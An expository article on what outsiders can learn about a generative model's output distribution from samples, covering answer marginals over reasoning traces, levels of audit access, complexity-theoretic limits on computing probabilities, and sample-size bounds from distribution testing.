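# What Samples Alone Reveal About a Generative Model's Distribution and Beliefs

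## What is a distribution that can be sampled but not computed?

A generative model is a computer program that uses random numbers to produce text, images, sound or other data. The best-known kind is the large language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Running such a model twice on the same prompt will usually produce two different outputs, but the probability of each possible output stays the same. Together, these probabilities make up the model's distribution.

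People outside the company that built a model often need facts about its distribution. A regulator may want to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and a customer may want to check that a paid service runs the model it advertises. Some researchers go further and read the frequencies of a model's answers as a record of what the model believes. An auditor is anyone outside the developer who tries to establish such facts. Most auditors can only ask for more outputs and look at them. Many of the probabilities they care about are definite numbers that nobody can feasibly compute, not even the developer, who has the program itself.

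### Drawing and calculating

A sampler is a procedure that turns random bits into an output. Rolling two dice and adding them up is close enough to one. Nobody has to write down that a seven comes up one time in six; the chance follows from the procedure, because six of the thirty-six possible rolls add up to seven. The same holds for any program S that reads m random bits:

P(x) = (number of bit strings r for which S(r) = x) / 2ᵐ

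With m = 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bit strings to go through, while drawing one output takes a single run.

Some of these counts have shortcuts, as the dice do, and theorists of computation classify distributions by what can be done efficiently. A distribution is samplable if an efficient procedure can draw outputs from it. It is computable if an efficient procedure can calculate the cumulative probability of any output, which is the total probability of everything up to and including that output when all possible outputs are in alphabetical order. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the probability of a single output, so a computable distribution has an evaluator, a procedure that takes an output and returns its probability. It also has a sampler, which picks a random number between 0 and 1 and searches for the first output whose cumulative probability exceeds it. Every computable distribution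 is therefore samplable, but there is no known method for turning every efficient sampler into an efficient procedure for calculating probabilities.

*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) treats generating outputs and evaluating their probabilities as separate tasks. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) compares families of text models on both. Ordinary language models do both efficiently. Energy-based models, which give each string a weight without making the weights add up to 1, can score a string efficiently but cannot sample efficiently. Models that write hidden text before the visible text are easy to sample from, but scoring the visible text is hard.

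### Fixed strings and final answers

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a fixed string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 form a string with a probability of 0.1. Kyunghyun Cho's lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) calls the ability to compute this probability exactly a major advantage of models that generate token by token. Cumulative probabilities can be calculated from the same numbers, so a language model's distribution over complete transcripts is computable.

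Auditors seldom care about complete transcripts. Many current models write a reasoning trace first, a stretch of working that may run to thousands of tokens, and only then an answer. The same answer can follow from a great many traces. Its overall probability is the answer marginal, which Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write as a sum. With x for the prompt, z for a trace and a for the answer,

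P(a|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(a|x,z),

where the sum runs over all traces z. Suppose that a model facing a yes-or-no question can write only three traces, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that these lead to "yes" with chances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Then

P(yes) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.61.

A single transcript contains one of the three traces. Someone who saw only that transcript and its token probabilities might estimate the model's chance of "yes" as 0.9 or 0.2, depending on which trace was sampled.

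The sum is easy to calculate for three traces, but for a real model it has too many terms to write out. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the vocabulary of Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, as 151,643 tokens, which makes more than 10⁵¹⁸⁰ possible traces of a thousand tokens. Keeping only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step still leaves about 10¹³⁰¹. When traces are this long, a few of them are also unlikely to carry most of the probability, as they do in the toy case. If the tokens of a thousand-token trace have a typical chance of 0.9 each, the whole trace has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and a billion traces like it would cover about 10⁻³⁷ of the total probability.

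A sum with many terms is not necessarily hard to compute. The sum of the probabilities of all traces and all answers has even more terms than the sum for one answer, yet it is known to equal 1. There could be a shortcut for an answer's marginal probability too, but *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that totals of this general kind can be intractable even when every next-token probability is easy to compute. That result bears on what the model's code would reveal.

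If we skip the trace and put the answer directly after the prompt, we can read off the probability that the model would give that answer without reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rightly distinguishes this "non-thinking" probability from the answer marginal. In the toy case, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues point out that hidden text makes the answer's probability hard to compute when it comes before the answer, but not when it comes after. If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1.

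We can sample from the answer marginal, P(a|x), simply by running the model and discarding the trace. We later discuss the statistics of what can be inferred about P(a|x) from repeated answers.

### Other sources of the difficulty

Even without a trace, an answer can usually be written as many different strings. Two programs can implement the same algorithm with different variable names, and a correct reply to a question may have endlessly many wordings. The probability that a model expresses a given meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, and someone also has to decide which strings those are.

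*Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) uses Diggle and Gratton's earlier distinction between prescribed models, which give a formula for the probability of the data, and implicit models, which specify only a procedure for producing data. Weather simulators and many image generators are implicit models. Such an image generator draws a list of random numbers z from a simple distribution and feeds it through a fixed function G, which returns the picture x = G(z). This defines a valid distribution over pictures, but computing the probability of a region of picture space requires finding all the values of z that G maps into that region and adding up their probability. Nobody knows how to do that when G is a deep network with more outputs than inputs.

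A model that starts from noise can still have a probability density that can be computed. A normalizing flow, for example, turns noise into pictures through invertible layers, so each picture traces back to exactly one list of random numbers and a formula gives its density. Tewari puts flows on the tractable side for this reason. The intractable side includes generative adversarial networks, which train the generator against a classifier that tries to spot its fakes, and diffusion models, which clean up a noisy picture step by step. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) notes that some models are both prescribed and implicit. A reasoning model is both in a slightly different way, because it is prescribed for whole transcripts and, for practical purposes, implicit for final answers.

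An agent's tools add randomness from outside the model. A search engine may return different pages tomorrow, and the model's token probabilities do not account for that variation. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2020) give the nearest formal treatment in *Adversarial Likelihood-Free Inference on Black-Box Generator*. They study simulators whose internal randomness has an unknown distribution, where computing the probability of an observation requires averaging over that distribution.

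Token probabilities can also be unavailable for commercial reasons, when a company calculates them every time its model runs but chooses not to share them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although one of them still got some probabilities from the older GPT-5.1. Unlike the other obstacles, a change of policy would remove this one.

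### Levels of access

Much of the apparent disagreement about auditing comes from different assumptions about what the auditor can do. The table groups these assumptions into five levels that cover the cases that matter, and its right-hand column shows what each level allows in the toy example.

| Access | What the auditor can do | With the three-trace model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | Draw complete outputs, separately, from one fixed distribution | Count how often "yes" comes up |
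| Chosen prompts | Write the prompt, then draw outputs | Compare the counts for two phrasings of the question |
| Prefix sampling | Fix the first part of the output and draw what comes next | Start from the trace with probability 0.3 and count its "yes" answers |
| Logit access | Read the next-token probabilities after any prefix | Calculate the 0.3 and the 0.2 exactly |
| Weights or code | Run the model privately and inspect its insides | All of the above, plus the internal computation |

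With both chosen prompts and prefix sampling, the auditor types some text and the model continues it, but a new prompt produces a new distribution, while a prefix keeps the same prompt and shows one branch of the same distribution, perhaps one so unlikely that ordinary sampling would never reach it. Price and colleagues describe prefix sampling as a natural model of closed commercial systems, but some companies no longer allow it. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a gateway that relays requests to many providers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request in which the user supplies the opening of the model's reply.

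Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Logit access is much stronger than prefix sampling because one query returns a whole list of these probabilities, while a sample returns one token. Even so, an auditor with full logit access, or with the weights, can't compute the answer marginal. The auditor can calculate any single term of the sum, but there are too many terms to add up.

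### The served configuration

The distribution of a model's output depends on its weights and on the decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into text. Operators can choose among several rules. Sampling with a temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1; values below 1 favour the likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

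The toy model shows how much the decoding settings can matter. If each of its traces is treated as a single token, P(yes) is 0.61 at temperature 1 with nothing cut off. It rises to about 0.72 at temperature 0.5, and is about 0.64 under top-k sampling with k = 2, which drops the least likely trace. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the first trace and answers "yes", so P(yes) is 1. It therefore makes little sense to talk about the model's real probability of "yes" without specifying the settings.

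The system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator puts before the user's question, works in the same way. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) counts it as part of the input x, and every probability above is conditional on x, so editing the system prompt can change all of them. The serving software can also affect the probabilities, which makes it a slight idealization to say that independent samples come from one fixed distribution. Price and colleagues queried five Qwen models repeatedly with identical prefixes and found that the returned probabilities could vary. With some software, they varied only when the server processed the query in a batch with other people's requests.

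An audit therefore concerns a served configuration: the weights, decoding rule, system prompt, software and any tools, as they stood when the auditor drew the samples. Outsiders often have to accept the provider's settings. The documentation for kimi-k2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists its temperature as unchangeable and its top-p as fixed at 0.95. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, some of the company's reasoning models accept a temperature setting only when the user sets reasoning effort to "none". This option is of little use to an auditor interested in the answer marginal, because without the reasoning traces the model samples from a different distribution.

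### Measuring distance and error

Saying that two configurations differ, or that an estimate is good, requires a measure of the distance between distributions. The usual one is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If two providers' models answer only "yes" or "no", and one says "yes" with probability 0.61 and the other with probability 0.55, the distance is 0.06. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, which here is ½(0.06 + 0.06) = 0.06. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no output in common.

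This measure limits the difference in probability for every event at once. If two configurations are within 0.06 of each other over complete outputs, their rates of refusals, insults or wrong answers cannot differ by more than 0.06. However, similar rates for such events do not imply a small distance over complete outputs. Suppose one configuration produces "Yes" with probability 0.40 and "Yes." with probability 0.21, while another has the two figures swapped, and both say "No" the rest of the time. Their distributions over strings are 0.19 apart, even though their distributions over answers are identical. An auditor therefore has to say which kind of outcome the distance refers to.

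Price and colleagues prefer total variation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative based on ratios of probabilities, partly because total variation is less sensitive to small changes in the support, the set of outputs with probability above zero. For example, raising top-k from 20 to 30 allows a few rare tokens that the stricter setting excludes. This can make the divergence infinite, while the total variation distance may barely change.

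The error in an estimate of a single probability can be measured in two ways. An additive error of 0.02 means that the estimate is off by at most 0.02, so the estimate of a true value of 0.61 could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.63. A multiplicative error of 10 percent means that the estimate is off by at most a tenth of the true value. The choice hardly matters for common answers, but it matters for rare ones. If a harmful output has a true chance of 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero is within an additive error of 0.02, even though a service that handles ten million requests a day would produce about a hundred such outputs daily. To be within a multiplicative error of 10 percent, the estimate would have to be between 0.9 and 1.1 in 100,000.

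## Would the model's code let an auditor compute its probabilities?

An auditor who has the model's weights, decoding rule and serving software has a full description of the sampler, which determines every probability in its distribution. The auditor can calculate the probability of a complete transcript by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For final answers, and for the outputs of samplers in general, complexity theorists have good reason to think that no efficient method exists. The hard cases include short programs that anyone can read, so the difficulty doesn't come from secrecy.

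### Samplable and computable families

A procedure runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such procedures can solve. Because growth only makes sense for problems of increasing size, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, define both kinds of distribution for a family D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, with one distribution for each size n:

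- The family is polynomial-time samplable if some randomized algorithm, given n, always stops within a polynomial number of steps and outputs each string x with probability exactly Dₙ(x).
- The family is polynomial-time computable if some algorithm, given n and x, takes polynomial time to calculate the cumulative probability of x under Dₙ.

A binary search turns cumulative probabilities into samples. Suppose the outputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the cumulative probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.63. The strings that start with 0 have a total probability of 0.5, which is less than 0.63, so the output must start with 1. The cumulative probability of 10 is 0.8, which exceeds 0.63, so the output is 10. The sampler outputs 10 whenever the random number falls between 0.5 and 0.8, which happens with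 probability 0.3, matching the probability of 10. The search makes one comparison per bit, so an output of 300 bits needs 300 comparisons even though there are 2³⁰⁰ possible outputs.

A program that reads exactly k random bits can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, so it can't produce a probability of exactly 1/3. *Concepts of Computationally Efficient Samplability* (Edmonds, 2017) describes a sampler that reads two bits, outputs 1 on 00, outputs 0 on 01 or 10, and starts again on 11. It outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/3 and 0 with probability exactly 2/3, but its running time has no fixed limit. Other definitions keep the time limit and allow a tiny error in the probabilities instead.

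### Reading a count off a probability

Computing an output's probability from a sampler means counting the random strings that lead to that output. The relevant class of problems is #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which covers counting the solutions to a problem when a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is counting the ways to complete a partly filled Sudoku grid. P^#P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time procedure could solve if it could get the answer to any #P problem in a single step.

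Bogdanov and Trevisan state that every samplable family is computable if and only if P = P^#P. That is, efficient samplers always have efficiently computable probabilities only if exact counting is easy. Edmonds proves both directions and credits the result to Miltersen. Edmonds states the condition as P = PP, where PP is the class of problems that ask whether a randomized procedure answers yes more than half the time. The two conditions are equivalent because anyone who can compare a count with any threshold can find the count by binary search.

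If counting is easy, an auditor can compute the model's probabilities. The auditor counts the random strings r for which the sampler's output S(r) comes no later than x in alphabetical order, then divides by the total number of random strings. The counting problem is in #P because checking any one r takes a single run of the sampler.

For the harder direction, consider a sampler that picks a random logical formula, picks "true" or "false" at random for each variable in it, and outputs the formula together with its resulting truth value. Each run is quick, because working out a formula's value for one assignment of its variables is easy. One formula that it might pick is

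(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃.

This is true only when x₃ is false and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true, which covers 3 of the 8 possible assignments. If the sampler picks this formula with probability q, then

P(this formula, "true") = q × 3/8.

We know q because we know how the sampler picks formulas. If q is 1/1024, an evaluator would return 3/8192, and multiplying by 1024 × 8 recovers the count of 3. For a formula with 300 variables and N satisfying assignments, the probability is q × N/2³⁰⁰, so dividing by q and multiplying by 2³⁰⁰ gives N. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete, so an efficient evaluator for this one simple sampler would give a fast method for every problem in #P. If P ≠ PP, which Edmonds describes as a widely held assumption, no such evaluator exists.

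### Settling for an approximation

An auditor rarely needs an exact count, and the computation needed for an approximation depends on the kind of error the auditor can accept. Approximating with a small additive error takes little computation, because an auditor with the code can hold the formula fixed and draw only the assignments. Out of 10,000 random assignments, about 3,750 will make the example formula true, and the estimate will usually be within 0.01 of 3/8. A formula with 300 variables needs no more draws than one with three, because the number of draws depends on the error allowed, not on the number of possible assignments.

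A procedure that guaranteed a multiplicative error of at most 10 percent would reveal whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. If a formula has none, its chance of coming out true is 0, so the estimate must be 0. If a formula with 300 variables has exactly one, its chance is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, so the estimate must be greater than 0. Deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to check. Sampling doesn't help, because in both cases any feasible number of draws would almost certainly all come out false.

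Some counting problems are easier to approximate because they have a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme, which gets within any chosen multiplicative error in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in one divided by the error. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves that language models can carry out such schemes when they sample their written reasoning, even for some problems where exact counting is intractable. An auditor could also use such a scheme if the count behind a probability had the right structure. Many of these schemes repeatedly sample from narrower and narrower sets of solutions, much as an auditor can narrow the set of outputs by choosing how they begin.

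### Generators and evaluators

Even a sampler simpler than the formula sampler, with a single layer of logic gates, can have probabilities that are hard to compute. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguish two kinds of polynomial-size circuit that can represent a distribution, an evaluator and a generator (their word for a sampler). Their hard example is a generator made of OR gates with at most three inputs each. An OR gate outputs 1 unless all its inputs are 0.

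A small version has three random bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, plus a random bit for each pair of them, z₁₂, z₁₃ and z₂₃. For each pair, the circuit outputs the z bit and the OR of that z bit with the pair's two x bits. In one possible output, z₁₂ and z₂₃ are 0, z₁₃ is 1, and all three ORs are 1. The OR for x₁ and x₃ is automatically 1 because z₁₃ is 1. The other two require both that x₁ or x₂ is 1 and that x₂ or x₃ is 1. Five of the eight settings of the x bits meet both conditions, so 5 of the 64 possible random strings produce this output, and its probability is 5/64.

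In a larger circuit, the choice of which z bits are 0 can encode any formula made of conditions of the form "xᵢ or xⱼ", and the probability of the output gives the number of assignments that satisfy it. Counting these assignments is #P-complete, even though finding one is trivial because setting every variable to 1 always works.

Kearns and colleagues also give an algorithm that reconstructs the OR-gate circuit exactly, up to the naming of its inputs, from samples alone. It runs in polynomial time if the number of inputs per gate is fixed. Most samplers are much harder to reconstruct from their outputs. For this one, an auditor who started with only samples could recover the generator's complete design and still have no feasible way to compute its probabilities, even though the design determines them.

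Computing probabilities can also be easier than generating samples. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor gives a class of distributions for which an evaluator can be learned, but finding even an approximate generator is infeasible. Tewari explains that in this construction, anyone can compute the probability of any outcome from public information, but generating a new valid outcome without a secret key requires inverting a cryptographic function.

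Digital signatures are a simplified example of how this can happen. Suppose each output is a random n-bit message followed by its signature, and every message has exactly one valid signature. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, so anyone can compute an output's probability, which is 1/2ⁿ if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. But only someone with the secret key can produce a signed message.

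This does not conflict with the binary search described earlier, because that search needs cumulative probabilities. Among all the strings that begin with a given message, the cumulative probability jumps at the valid signature, so anyone who could compute it could search for the jump and forge the signature. Being able to compute the probability of each individual output does not guarantee being able to sample, which is the reason Edmonds gives for defining computable distributions by their cumulative probabilities.

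### Questions about the whole distribution

Auditors may also want to know about whole distributions, such as whether two parts of a model's output are independent or whether two models have the same distribution. In *The Complexity of Deciding Statistical Properties of Samplable Distributions*, Watson (2015) studies how hard it is to settle such questions given the sampler's circuit, which could in principle make them easier to answer than they are from samples alone.

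Having the model's code does not make exact questions about its probabilities easy to answer. Suppose a sampler outputs a single bit by evaluating a fixed formula on a random assignment. The bit is perfectly fair only when exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula, so checking fairness is again a counting problem. C₌P is the class of problems of deciding whether a randomized procedure answers yes with probability exactly one half. Watson proves that deciding whether a sampler's output is uniform is complete for this class, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in it. The same holds for deciding whether the parts of the output are fully independent, and for deciding whether they are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves the probabilities unchanged. These results hold even for circuits only three layers deep.

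Allowing some tolerance helps, but the problem still appears to be hard. One version asks for a way to distinguish a sampler within total variation distance 0.12 of some exchangeable distribution from one at least 0.49 away from all of them. Watson shows that this problem is complete for SZK (statistical zero knowledge), a class of problems for which a powerful prover can convince a checker of the answer while revealing nothing else. Cryptographers rely on some problems in this class being hard. Sahai and Vadhan had earlier proved that deciding whether two samplers' distributions are close or far apart is also complete for SZK.

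Having the weights of two models therefore gives no general method for finding the distance between their distributions. The additive estimates above are easy to compute because sampling measures the probability of one chosen event well. Total variation distance, however, is defined by the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions, and that event can be hard to find.

Very simple samplers are an exception. If each output bit depends on at most two random bits, Watson's algorithms can decide whether the output bits are fully independent and whether they are exchangeable, in time proportional to the size of the sampler's circuit. These algorithms do not apply to language models, because each token can depend on all the random choices before it.

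### From worst cases to trained networks

A reasoning model can have the same problem as the formula sampler. A model could receive a formula in its prompt, write "true" or "false" for each variable with probability 0.5, evaluate the formula and give the result as its answer. Each token it writes would have a next-token probability of 0.5 or 1. The marginal probability that it answers "true" is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly is as hard as counting those assignments.

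Some language models can behave in this way, at least in theory. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proves that language models that write out intermediate steps can represent the same distributions over strings as probabilistic Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that uses random bits. The proof concerns idealized networks, including ones whose numerical precision grows with the length of the text. It shows what these networks could do with suitable weights but doesn't establish that training would produce such weights.

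The hardness theorems leave open whether an auditor could efficiently compute a particular trained model's probabilities. If counting is hard, they rule out an efficient method that works for every sampler and every output. But a problem with no efficient method for the worst case may still be efficiently solvable on most instances, as Impagliazzo points out in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. A trained network is one particular sampler, and most of the prompts that auditors care about do not contain logic puzzles with 300 variables. If almost every trace that follows "What is 7 × 8?" ends in 56, a few hundred samples will estimate that answer's probability well enough for most purposes. In other cases, the first few sentences of a trace might determine the answer, and an auditor who knew this could ignore the thousands of tokens that follow. The theorems also concern families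 of growing size, while a released model has a fixed size and a limited context, so strictly speaking they do not apply to any single answer marginal of such a model.

We also cannot conclude that probabilities are easy to compute for trained networks. Bogdanov and Trevisan call applying average-case theory to natural problems an outstanding open question. Even for random formulas of a standard, heavily studied type, they report a belief that certain cases are hard but give no proof.

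A pseudorandom generator produces a distribution that can be sampled efficiently but whose probabilities cannot be computed efficiently. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that efficient tests cannot tell from a truly random one. Only a tiny fraction of long strings can come from a seed, so a program that computed each string's probability would return 0 for nearly all truly random strings and a positive number for every string from the generator. An efficient program of this kind would therefore tell the two apart, which no efficient test can do. The difficulty affects typical outputs, not just a few contrived ones. Ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce such a generator, but a developer could deliberately build one into a model.

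Whether an auditor could compute a trained network's probabilities from its code is largely an empirical question. Some researchers try to estimate probabilities from a network's internal structure, mainly for outputs too rare to find by sampling.

### What the weights add to an audit

Weights are still useful to an auditor. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need much more than black-box access, which lets them only send prompts and read replies. They class access to next-token probabilities as grey-box. White-box access covers weights, activations (the numbers a network computes internally) and the ability to train the model further. They also ask for outside-the-box access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

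Much of the argument is convincing. With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to search for prompts that make the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back. Sampling the unmodified model might never reveal those abilities.

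Internal evidence can also support a claim that a model does not do something. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether the user had seemed conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such tailoring than sampled conversations would be. The inference depends on how good the classifier is, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

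None of these tests computes an intractable probability. A gradient search may find a prompt that produces dangerous advice, but the auditor still has to run the model many times to estimate how often the prompt does so after a long reasoning trace. Having the weights makes this easier, because the auditor can start from any prefix and run the model privately, without showing the developer the test prompts. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

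They also write that a finite number of queries cannot give guarantees about a black-box system without additional assumptions. This is true of guarantees that cover every possible prompt, since the model could fail on a prompt nobody tried, and of claims that an output has a probability of exactly zero. For one fixed prompt, the assumptions can be quite weak. If the draws are independent and the served configuration stays the same, the observed frequency of an answer is unlikely to be far from its true probability, however the model works internally. An auditor who has the weights will usually have to estimate an answer's marginal probability from samples too.

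## What can independent samples measure, and how many does it take?

An auditor can measure the probability of an event with a modest number of samples if the event is recognizable in an output, such as a refusal or a final answer of "yes". For other questions, the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible outputs and soon exceeds what anyone could draw.

### The frequency of an event

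The auditor sends the same prompt n times, counts the outputs in which the event occurs and divides by n. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pote and Meel (2023), in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers*, state separately for overestimates and underestimates, limits how often this frequency can mislead. Combining the two cases, with p for the true probability and t for the margin of error,

P(|frequency − p| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

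With 1,000 samples, the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality falls to 0.05 at t = 0.043. If 300 of those samples are "yes", the auditor can report 30 percent with a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. This margin is conservative because the inequality holds for every value of p. The usual approximation uses the observed frequency and gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 0.028, or about 2.8 points. As with the random logical formulas, the number of possible outputs doesn't affect the margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

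An auditor can use one set of samples to estimate the probabilities of many events. For 100 events at once, the Hoeffding margin grows only to 6.4 points, provided that the auditor chose the events before looking at the outputs. Suppose someone reads 1,000 replies, notices an odd phrase in three of them and reports its frequency. They should draw fresh samples to measure that phrase, because they have in effect searched through thousands of phrases to find it.

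Collecting more samples does not correct labeling errors. If 1 percent of replies are dangerous, and the auditor's classifier catches all of them but also flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, the measured rate will approach about 3 percent as the sample grows. The inequality also assumes independent draws from one distribution. Ten replies within one conversation don't meet this assumption, because each depends on the ones before it.

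### Why long outputs defeat counting

A complete transcript is also an event, but its frequency in a sample reveals almost nothing about its probability. A thousand-token trace may have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. If an auditor draws 1,000 such traces, they will almost certainly all be different, so each will have a frequency of 0.001. The additive error is below 0.001, which is within Hoeffding's bound, but the estimate is too high by a factor of 10⁴³. A trace with a probability of one in a million would usually have the same frequency if it appeared at all, so the auditor cannot tell which of the two traces is more probable.

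Learning a distribution over N possible outputs to within total variation distance ε takes on the order of N/ε² samples. Distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which questions about a distribution can be answered with fewer. Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, defines a test as a procedure that uses samples to decide whether a distribution has some property or is more than ε away from every distribution that has it. The procedure must give the right answer with a fixed probability, often two-thirds, in either case. If the distribution lacks the property but is within ε of one that has it, either answer is acceptable.

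The most studied property is uniformity, which means that all N outputs are equally likely. Testing for it takes on the order of √N/ε² samples. Canonne shows that testing against any other fully specified distribution takes no more than this, apart from constant factors, which matters because auditors don't expect a chatbot's outputs to be uniform.

*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2015) explains where the √N comes from by comparing the uniform distribution with one that spreads its probability evenly over a randomly chosen half of the outputs. The two are 0.5 apart. With far fewer than √N samples, neither is likely to produce any output twice, and the auditor can't tell them apart from a list without repeats because the auditor doesn't know which half to expect.

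Once repeats appear, the auditor can count them to tell the two distributions apart. Two independent samples match with probability Σp(x)², which is 1/N for the uniform distribution and 2/N for the half-sized one. With N = 10,000 and 500 samples, there are 124,750 pairs, so the auditor expects about 12 matching pairs in the first case and 25 in the second. That difference is usually large enough, even though the auditor has seen at most a twentieth of the possible outputs. A distribution slightly different from uniform may produce only slightly more matches, and detecting a small excess takes more samples, which is why the rate contains ε².

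Comparing two samplers is harder when the auditor knows neither distribution. The number of samples needed rises to the order of N^(2/3), unless ε is so small that the √N/ε² term is larger. Outputs that are common under both samplers produce many matches, and random variation in those matches can hide a difference among the rarer outputs. An auditor who knew one of the distributions could identify the common outputs and allow for them.

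Estimating entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, takes on the order of N/log N samples, as does estimating the size of the support. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024) cites a 2011 paper by Gregory and Paul Valiant that established both rates. The table compares the rates, leaving out constants and the dependence on ε.

| Question | Order of samples | N = 1 million | 100-bit outputs |
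|---|---|---|---|
| Does the distribution equal a known one? | √N | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Are two unknown distributions equal? | N^(2/3) | 10,000 | 10²⁰ |
| What is the entropy or the support size? | N/log N | 70,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| What is the whole distribution? | N | 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ |

A hundred bits is about six tokens from Qwen's vocabulary. Drawing 10¹⁵ samples at a million per second would take more than 30 years. For this reason, Adar (2026), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, calls independent samples ineffective for long strings. An auditor who can choose how the output begins needs far fewer samples.

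These rates describe the worst case. If a model puts 99 percent of its probability on five answers, a few hundred samples will reveal nearly all of its behaviour, and the number of other strings it could write hardly matters. The rates matter most when a model spreads its probability thinly, as it does when writing long free text.

The first two rows of the table understate the samples an audit would need, because they cover tests of exact equality. Price and colleagues found that a server's probabilities can vary between identical queries, so even an honest provider's model may not match a reference copy exactly. An auditor would want a tolerant test, which accepts small differences but detects large ones. Canonne notes that tolerant testing typically takes many more samples. Even in the simple case of estimating the distance to the uniform distribution, the table in Canonne and colleagues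 shows the number of samples growing as N/log N.

Support size is also hard to estimate because a model could have a million outputs with probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ each, and no feasible sample would contain any of them. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, therefore assume that every possible output has a probability of at least 1/k. They then prove that estimating support size to within a fixed fraction of k requires on the order of k/log k samples, and that this many is enough. Without a minimum probability, no estimator can guarantee any accuracy. A language model sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded gives some probability to every string up to its maximum length, so an auditor would learn very little from the size of its support anyway.

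### The birthday test

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly more than half. The same arithmetic can turn repeated outputs into an estimate of a model's variety. If N outputs are equally likely, a batch of M samples contains no duplicate with a probability of about e^(−M²/2N). Setting this to one half gives

N ≈ M² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72M².

If about half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, then N is about 115,000.

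*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) introduced this test for generative adversarial networks, then the leading image generators. Two generated pictures are almost never identical in every pixel, so a program selected the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and the researchers checked them by eye for duplicates. For two generators trained on photographs of celebrity faces, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. Arora and Zhang used the rougher rule N ≈ M² and put the support below about 160,000, fewer than the 200,000 or so photographs in the training set. A third generator needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces by their rule and 720,000 by the formula above.

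The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the generators had apparently not memorized their data. They produced new faces, but too few different ones. Diffusion models have since replaced this kind of generator for most purposes, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

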